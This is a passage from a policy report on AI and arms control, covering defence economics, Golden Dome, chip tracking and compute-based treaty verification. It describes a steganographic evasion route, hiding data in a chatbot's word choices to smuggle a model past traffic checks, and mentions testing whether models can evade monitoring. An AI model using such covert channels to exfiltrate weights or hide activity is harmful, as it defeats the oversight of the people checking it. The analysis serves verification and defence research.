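The bottom-right entry means that either side might win or lose everything. Drexler writes that states with confidence in each other and a clear view of their options would choose to cooperate, but the payoffs do not support this. If a race is worth 0 to A on average, then when B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. When B seeks domination, A gets 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. A does better by seeking domination whatever B does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This holds even on a very pessimistic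 view of the race, unless the race is worse for A than losing outright.

Deterring cheating therefore depends on detection. Suppose that B cooperates while A secretly seeks domination. If B catches A in time and answers in kind, both end up in the race, which is worth 0 to each. If the chance of this is p, A can expect 100 × (1 − p) from cheating, so A gains nothing by cheating once p reaches 5 percent. This threshold is low because the payoffs for cooperation (95) and domination (100) are so close. Drexler admits in a footnote that the gap reflects material welfare and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If domination is worth 200, A gains by cheating unless p is at least 52.5 percent.

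These thresholds also assume A is certain that B will cooperate. If A has doubts, it must weigh the chance of losing 100 if B cheats undetected. The next table shows how confident A has to be, assuming both sides are equally good at catching each other.

| Chance of catching and answering a cheat | Confidence needed if winning is worth 100 | Confidence needed if winning is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
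| 5% | 100% | Cooperation never pays |
| 50% | 53% | Cooperation never pays |
| 75% | 26% | 36% |
| 90% | 11% | 12% |

With 90 percent detection, even a deeply suspicious government does better by cooperating, whether winning is worth 100 or 200. With poor detection, cooperation works only between governments that already trust each other. Detection must also leave time to respond. This is a problem for Drexler's scenario, because an AI that can build defences within months might build offensive weapons just as quickly.

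Defences help by changing the payoffs. If strong defences cut the winner's gain to 90 and the loser's loss to 20, mutual cooperation would be each side's first choice, as it is for Rousseau's hunters. A government that was 80 percent sure its rival would cooperate should then cooperate even without monitoring. Whether AI is producing such defences depends on the type of attack.

### Cyber defence

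The best evidence so far comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

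An attacker could use the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in controlled tests that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that takes human professionals days. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. Its improvement at finding them was harder to measure, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

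So Mythos Preview improved most at the skill that attackers need and defenders need less. Defenders had a head start to offset this, but its value depended largely on how quickly they could repair what they found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by 2 November, of which 217 were labelled "fixed". VulnCheck sells security data and is openly sceptical of the project, and the record is incomplete, since Mozilla alone made more than 217 repairs. But HotHardware reports that some volunteer maintainers of free software asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Epoch AI estimates that models on the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview by about November, when much of the repair work had yet to be done.

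These flaws have not led to the feared wave of attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years and that Mythos mainly makes them cheaper. If so, smaller states and criminals gain the most in attack. To gain in defence, organisations must be able to repair software quickly. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, doubts that poorer organisations will benefit much, and says that operators of critical infrastructure find repairs especially difficult.

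Searching for a software flaw looks the same whether the searcher means to fix it or use it, so a rival cannot tell a defensive AI project from an offensive one. But a software patch is not a weapon, and a patch to a widely used free program protects Russian and Chinese users as well as American ones. Governments could therefore share this kind of defence with their rivals at little risk, although their spies would lose any flaws they were secretly using. Better defences could also compensate for poor verification. Cyber weapons are nearly impossible to count from outside, but a promise not to use them is safer to accept from a rival that would gain little by breaking it.

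### Drones and air defence

Drones favour the attacker on Jervis's test of how much it costs to offset a dollar spent on attack. CWPS (2025), an advocacy group, argues that cheap autonomous drones have created an era in which offence dominates, though this is an opinion and not the result of a study. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile defence programme, says in El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* that firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term.

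AI might make defence cheaper relative to attack. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $2 million, so the defender spends $40 for every dollar of attack. If software that can recognise and track drones allows a $25,000 interceptor to do the job, the defender spends 50 cents. But the attacker can also use AI to fly drones in larger groups or without a radio link that the defender can jam. The attacker also chooses the target, so the defender has to protect every power station and airfield.

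Expensive defences can still be worth having. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that without missile defences, hundreds and perhaps thousands more people would have died in the recent war in the Middle East. The constraint is then how many interceptors a country can make and buy. Spadilliero (2026) draws lessons for American production from the difficulty of getting enough of them after Iran's strikes on Israel. For now, the side with more factories has the advantage, whether it is attacking or defending.

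Defence is hard to tell from offence with AI-enabled weapons, because a drone that can ram another drone could probably ram a truck, and only the software and the range would differ. A rival cannot see the software, and an update could change it overnight. Physical limits are a more reliable sign that a weapon is defensive. Guns and lasers fixed to the ground fit Jervis's rule that weapons which cannot advance are the most clearly defensive. Short-range mobile systems are more clearly defensive than long-range ones, but Egypt's attack in 1973 shows that an army can attack under their cover.

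### Biological defence

Rivals can welcome each other's defences against disease more easily than any other kind, since an epidemic stopped in one country is less likely to reach the next. Fearon thinks that the worst effect of advanced AI on security will be to help individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States and China may share an interest in preventing this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes similar cooperation between rival powers to maintain the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

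Drexler suggests using AI to monitor the manufacture of DNA to order (gene synthesis) worldwide, so that nobody could make a pandemic organism undetected. He concedes that so much power to intervene raises dystopian possibilities. More modest measures, such as air filters, masks, early detection of outbreaks and checks on DNA orders, would protect a population without threatening anyone else's.

Vaccine research is more ambiguous. Scientists may have to create a dangerous virus to test a vaccine against it, and a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release the virus with less fear. Keeping a vaccine secret would therefore raise suspicion, which sharing it would remove. The case for biological defence rests on this kind of reasoning and has no results comparable to Glasswing's. Fearon expects the technology's many legitimate uses to make cooperation extremely hard.

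### Missile defence and the nuclear objection

Long-range nuclear missiles reverse Jervis's argument, because a state that can protect its cities from retaliation has less to fear from striking first. Jervis writes that under nuclear deterrence, the offensive weapons are the ones that provide defence.

A missile shield that is nearly useless against a full attack may still look effective to a government planning to strike first, and this can alarm its rival. Suppose a state has 400 warheads and its rival's shield can stop 90 percent of those that arrive. If the state fires them all, 40 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 95 percent of them, only 20 remain to retaliate, and two get through. AI that can find mobile missiles makes this problem worse, because fewer warheads would survive a first strike.

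This reasoning lay behind the 1972 ABM Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that defending against a large Soviet attack was infeasible and that it was better to give the Soviets less reason to strike first or build more missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. It allowed each country two small defended sites, later cut to one, which could protect the capital or a field of missile silos. Defences around silos were less alarming because they helped missiles survive to retaliate but left cities exposed.

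In January 2025, President Trump ordered Golden Dome, a shield meant to stop missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The plans so far are more limited. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to protect American leaders from a surprise strike and the country from an attack by a state like North Korea. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to carry out Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

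The most contested part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which no country has yet deployed. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme* reports plans for flight tests in 2027 and an attempted interception in 2029. Only a few orbiting satellites are within reach of a given launch site at any moment, so critics cited in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* say that stopping even ten missiles might take tens of thousands of them. AI could combine sensor data and assign targets faster, but it could not change the orbits that keep most satellites out of reach. Fearon also notes that nobody can test such a complex system at full scale.

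The limited first stage is closer to what the ABM Treaty allowed. The treaty could permit a defended capital because protecting leaders from a surprise strike protects the ability to retaliate. But an outside observer cannot easily distinguish a shield that will stay limited from the first stage of a much larger one, and Trump's order describes the larger one. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* argues that they would object to strong American defences even without interceptors in space.

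Supporters reply that the threat is growing regardless. The Atlantic Council cites a forecast that North Korea could have 50 missiles able to reach the United States by 2035, and notes that Trump's order also aims to guarantee America's ability to retaliate. This is a good argument for a thin defence against small arsenals, which has little effect on a rival with hundreds of missiles that would survive an attack. It is a weaker argument for a defence against Russia and China. If Fearon is right, they could get round even an excellent shield, for example by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country, and the shield would have led to an arms race and little safety. If he is wrong, the shield would give a rival reason to strike first.

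Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model can show both effects of a defence. With the invented numbers used earlier, A needed a 0.43 chance of detecting secret arming from outside. If A's defences cut what B could get by arming from 9 to 7, B would have less reason to cheat, and a 0.21 chance would be enough. But if the same defences also made attacking more attractive to A, moving the conflict values from 6 and 3 to 6.6 and 2.7, the chance needed would rise to 0.40, erasing nearly all the benefit.

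### If one side's defences arrive first

These dangers are greatest while one side is close to having a working shield and the other is not. The side that is behind can still retaliate but expects to lose that ability. It might build more missiles, try to sabotage its rival's AI projects, or attack before the shield is finished. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, writes that a state feels an "imperative to strike first" when it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Because the danger comes from this belief, as Karl Mueller points out there, even a shield that would never work could provoke an attack.

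CSIS finds it hard to imagine Beijing or Moscow launching a massive nuclear strike, the most extreme possible response, because of Golden Dome. It expects them to develop weapons that can defeat the system. War on the Rocks says the project has already made Russia's earlier complaints more credible and has reportedly inspired similar projects in China and North Korea. Uneven progress is therefore more likely to lead to a longer arms race than to an attack, with each government seeing its own programme as a response to the other's.

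Drexler recognises the risk of a pre-emptive strike against a state that is confident of winning. He hopes that because AI progress is so hard to predict, neither side will ever be confident, and that this uncertainty will push both towards cooperation. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities is the main danger, because governments miscalculate. Uncertainty could have either effect, depending on whether leaders respond with caution or by assuming the worst. Under Drexler's plan, the change of course also comes late, when a government that is ahead has least reason to share its lead.

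The obvious remedy is to share the defences, but the United States and Russia tried and failed to build parts of a joint missile defence system under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. Russia also wanted a legally binding guarantee that American interceptors would not be aimed at its missiles, and never got one. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to reassure a rival, but explaining how an interceptor works also reveals how to evade it. Sharing launch warnings reveals less, and sharing software repairs or vaccines less still, so those would be better places to start.

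The alternative is to phase defences in, with agreed limits at each step. A limit on interceptors would have to depend on how many of the rival's missiles would survive a first strike, not on how many it owns. If stopping one warhead takes four interceptors, a limit of 100 would stop 25 warheads. That would hardly matter to a state that could retaliate with 200 warheads, but it would leave a state with only 20 unable to retaliate. Before either side built a large shield, both would therefore need missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines that the other cannot find. Jervis's doubly stable nuclear world depends on such submarines.

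Defences would become more useful after deep cuts, when even a few hidden warheads matter. If each side kept 50 warheads, a shield able to stop 20 would be good protection against cheating. It would also weaken the other side's permitted 50, so the two sides would have to expand their shields together and keep them small. Satellites could count interceptors in silos on the ground, much as they count missiles. Interceptors in orbit are harder to identify, and limiting them might require inspecting satellites before launch. No country has yet put an interceptor into orbit, so governments could still agree on a limit before either side had any to give up.

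## Could limits on AI itself be verified?

Whether rival governments could verify limits on AI itself depends on which AI the limits cover. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill a large building and draw as much electricity as a small town. But the software that steers an autonomous drone runs on a chip inside the drone, where no satellite can see it and an engineer can replace it in minutes.

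### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider two features of any technology with both civilian and military uses. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart. If this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and industry rely on the technology. If it is used everywhere, inspectors will learn about much more than the weapon in question. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these features and compared the results with the history of arms control.

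| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Secrets at risk, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Close inspection necessary but tolerable: nuclear material | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail: drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since the 1970s |

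A technology can change category as its military and civilian uses become easier or harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both when they proposed a missile freeze in 1964. By 1971 the missiles sat in silos that American analysts could easily distinguish from a space centre. Better satellites were therefore only part of the reason SALT I worked without inspectors. Over the same years, spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

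Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone. Any difference between a military AI system and a civilian one would be in the code, and states will not want to show rivals code that could reveal something about their other systems. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of which AI they have, although a violation would then be discovered only after it had done damage.

This forecast treats AI as a single technology. A rule on the size of a training run avoids half of the problem, because inspectors would not have to tell a chatbot from a targeting system. The other half remains, since one data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army. There is no direct historical test of such a rule. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them.

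### Finding the chips

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is easier to track than code because few companies can make the best chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks: one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each new chip to the data centre that installs it.

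Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and smaller or unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house far fewer chips, about 15 percent, but it looked only for the largest sites.

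Cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of sites in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. One program for sorting satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below that. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

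Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, or with difficulty 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking the chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could locate chips by sending them signals, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. This would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies a chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

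If governments can control the supply of new chips, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. A chip registry is therefore more useful if governments set it up early, while few chips are untracked.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what ran on them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this into three questions. Did the chips run the jobs that the owner declared? Did those jobs obey the rules? Did the chips also run something else? Most technical proposals answer all three with some version of the following procedure:

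1. The host keeps a full record of each job, including the code, the data and the results.
2. A device on the data centre's cables computes a short digital fingerprint of the traffic, called a hash, and sends only the fingerprints to the other state. They do not reveal the data, but if the host alters a record later, the record will no longer match its fingerprint.
3. The other state picks fingerprints at random, and the host delivers the matching records to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
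4. Computers there re-run the jobs, compare the results and test whether any job broke a rule. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Random sampling keeps verification manageable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

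Inspectors then add up the verified jobs. If these account for nearly all the work the chips could have done, no room is left for a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it has to be very precise. Large training runs take 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or more. If each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, a site with 100,000 of them performs roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ a year. A secret run of 10²⁵ would use less than 1 percent of the site's annual total, and one of 10²⁴ less than a tenth of a percent. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known sites does not get harder in principle as the permitted size falls, because the regime watches every chip. This holds only if it does. If inspectors rely on totals, each cut in the limit requires a more accurate total.

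Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check that needs no access to code. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly within each group but restrict the cables between groups. The site could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model. The host would reveal few secrets, but it would have to give up large training runs at that site, including legal ones.

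Cankaya and colleagues found that a host could evade checks on outgoing traffic by hiding data in the small random choices a chatbot makes between words. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. They suggest making the calculations exactly repeatable, so that a re-run would expose any altered answer.

### What exists and what someone must build

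Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers, which they consider largely independent of one another.

| Layer | What it does | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity in a form that is hard to fake | Early versions exist, but new designs need several years | A supplier could hide a backdoor |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | Designs only | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
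| Power meters and similar sensors | Readings show whether declared jobs explain all the activity | Sensors and neutral data centres still to build | Depends on re-running jobs reliably |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready with little preparation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready with little preparation | Staff may lie well |
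| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | In use now | Hard to prove a violation to others |

The three layers that rely on people are available first, but they are not fully independent. If they were, and each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66 percent chance. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

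Estimates of how long the technical layers would take vary. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect one type, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, to need somewhat under two years of design and testing, and most other mechanisms to need years of research. New features inside chips would take longest, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock. Harack and colleagues also see no way to check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

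Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split a training run among many small sites with little loss. Verification would still depend on governments deciding to fund it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their network device would take a small team of engineers a few months, plus parts, which would cost less than the engineers. But nobody has built it yet, and Harack and colleagues say the cost and time of installing such equipment at full scale are open questions.

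The nearest thing to a trial shows how much secrecy hinders verification, even between partners. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, an AI evaluation organisation, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A government would hardly trust its rival's inspector in this way, though it would trust one it had helped to choose. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

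### A duty to declare training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would limit nothing else, so both countries could go on developing AI as fast as they liked, but neither would be taken by surprise.

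National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask to visit the site. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next.

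Daley argues that warning would appeal to both governments if each expects small leads to come and go, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A government that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to warn anyone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind and argues that the United States could slow its own development without losing the lead. An American official who believes this has less need of a deal with China, though a lead that short is hard to count on.

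Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. An invented sequence for the reference case illustrates this. At first the secretariat receives only each site's total chip use. These totals reveal little sensitive information, but the secretariat cannot use them to distinguish a secret training run from customers' ordinary work. So the governments add hourly power and network readings, which would expose a large run. An AI system that analysed those readings might also work out how large the rival's next model is, when a run failed and on which nights the army needed the chips. The host responds by blurring the figures so that they are accurate only to within 1 percent. On a site with 100,000 H100s, that is enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations each year. Opponents of the agreement point to the gap and demand inspectors, who would learn even more.

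Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

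Daley says only that better checking can worsen another problem. The sequence stops if some method catches more cheating without revealing more to the rival. Re-running sampled jobs in a neutral data centre would do that if both sides trusted the building, the computers and the guards. More detailed records and better analysis would catch more cheating but also reveal more to the rival, and AI is likely to deliver these improvements first.

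The agreement also has to detect violations quickly. A site with 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and one of 10²⁶ in about a month. Monthly records would therefore reveal a short run only after it had ended. They might deter a government that feared exposure, but they would not give its rival time to respond.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, have drafted a much stricter treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight above 10²², according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Inspectors at the training site would check that the code used only approved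 techniques, and would leave all data there. An international body could halt a run that showed worrying abilities. On-site inspectors would solve the timing problem, but the treaty would require far more of the leading country than Daley's duty to declare does. It would also cover very small sites, since 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days.

### What happens when training needs less compute

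The published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the level at which training becomes illegal anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lower the limit, the smaller a hidden site could be and still break the rule. The table shows how long a run would take, assuming the same chip speed as before.

| Size of run (operations) | 10,000 H100s: satellites would probably notice the site | 1,000 H100s: cooling like a hospital's | 100 H100s: fits in a container |
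|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be fairly hard to break using small hidden sites, because a state would need a large cluster or a long time. A limit of 10²⁴ could be broken with one container of computing hardware in a warehouse. A state could also cheat faster by linking several small sites over the internet.

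The safer limit already misses important models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A duty to declare runs above 10²⁶ would not have covered those models.

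Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why compute has become a poorer guide to a model's ability. Pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, once took 90 to 99 percent of the compute, and using more compute reliably produced a better model. Developers now make much of their progress by training models on text that other models wrote and by improving a finished model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. Regulators often don't count the compute used for this work.

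Better AI methods make limits harder to verify every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an illustrative rate, something that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ about four years later. A state that had hidden a few hundred chips at the start could then reach that ability without adding more. Governments could keep lowering the limit to match, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and find much smaller sites.

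One response is to limit something other than compute, such as pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but points out that loss does not measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. Figures reported by IT之家 support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

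Kaplan would combine several measures, including testing finished models, testing whether they can evade monitoring, placing resident outside auditors in companies, and requiring a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These measures fit the risk better than counting operations, but they need much more access. An inspector can count chips without learning how a rival trains its models, whereas a resident auditor would see most of the training process. Companies in one country may accept that, but between Washington and Beijing it would restart the sequence Daley describes.

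Compute limits are therefore most useful for the next few years and for the largest projects. Governments could check them with equipment that engineers know how to build. A single limit fixed for a decade would soon cover the wrong models, but the records and chip registry would still be useful.

### AI inside weapons

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to regulate AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent even after five years of serious effort. They cite technical limits and severe political obstacles. The weapons move around, armies use them for their most sensitive work, and checking compliance with a detailed rule would require examining them closely.

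There is also no way yet to measure a neural network and prove to a sceptical rival that it will not choose targets on its own. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors told banned missiles from permitted ones by a physical measurement that any trained expert could repeat. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have made progress, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think the researchers' methods give evidence that all experts would accept.

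Proposals for autonomous weapons consequently focus more on rules than on verification. Fujimoto and Benz cite one that would ban the use of such weapons without human control, seek agreement on levels of autonomy and make governments more open about what they have deployed. Even with a complete copy of the software, an inspector could not confirm that a human was in control, because an update could replace that software overnight. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding limits, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, in which they share information without accepting limits.

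Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour helps only in part. From outside, an air strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software chose, so a rule about human control is hard to check even after the event. A rule about where weapons may go or what they may attack is easier to check. States have verified limits in specific places before: inspectors under the Korean armistice counted weapons only at designated ports of entry, and those under the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel worked in particular zones. Two rivals could similarly keep all armed drones out of a border strip, whether or not they use AI.

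The fingerprint method might also help settle disputes. Each army could record who authorised every strike and send its rival only the fingerprints of these records, then reveal the relevant record if an attack hit something it should not have. The army could not rewrite the record afterwards, but it could still enter a false one at the time unless the rival had examined the recording device inside the weapon, the kind of access armies are least likely to grant.

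### Threats in place of inspections

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without the rival's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state knows this, none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks. They argue that data centres are vulnerable and that states already have the means and motive to threaten them, so the sensible course is to make the standoff stable.

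Deterrence by sabotage is arms control only if the two sides at least tacitly agree on what would provoke an attack, and that agreement is the hardest part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists the requirements for such deterrence as clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Large training runs might be fairly easy to disrupt, but governments may be too slow to develop the methods, and a project might recover from one attack. Security would also have to keep the model from terrorists while leaving rival states able to watch and sabotage the project.

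*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising way to avoid a race, since each side slows down when it expects the other to interfere. But it warns that the threat of interference could escalate into war. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left as a deterrent, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

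Deterrence also requires checking. Before a government can decide whether to attack, it has to find out what its rival is training, without the host's help. If it attacks by mistake, it damages a civilian data centre and perhaps starts a conflict, whereas a mistaken alarm under Daley's agreement leads to a request for a visit. Both approaches weaken as compute needs fall, because a project that fits in a container is hard to sabotage and hard to inspect.

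Daley's agreement and the threat of sabotage could support each other for a time. A declared threshold would give both governments a red line they understood, and the threat of sabotage would give the leading state a reason to declare its training runs, which the agreement alone does not provide. But the security measures that make inspections trustworthy also protect projects from sabotage. As those measures improved, the threat of sabotage would weaken or be replaced by a threat of missile strikes.

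## Whom would states trust to inspect, and what access would they refuse?

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who staffed the secretariat in Daley's agreement, what those staff could ask to see and whether a government could turn them away. Better sensors do not settle these questions, but past treaties give some evidence of what governments will accept.

### Who has done the inspecting

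The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes an Uppsala University database of arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026 the centre ran a two-day event where teams searched the data for lessons about AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 "verified compliance mechanisms" in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is roughly one arrangement for checking one obligation, so a treaty can contain several. For each mechanism, the database records who inspects, how much access they get and what the check is for, such as confirming a first declaration or answering a challenge from another state.

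*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts behind the percentages, although it puts the number of agreements at 31. The multilateral counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral treaties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' own inspectors | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution, either new or already existing | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

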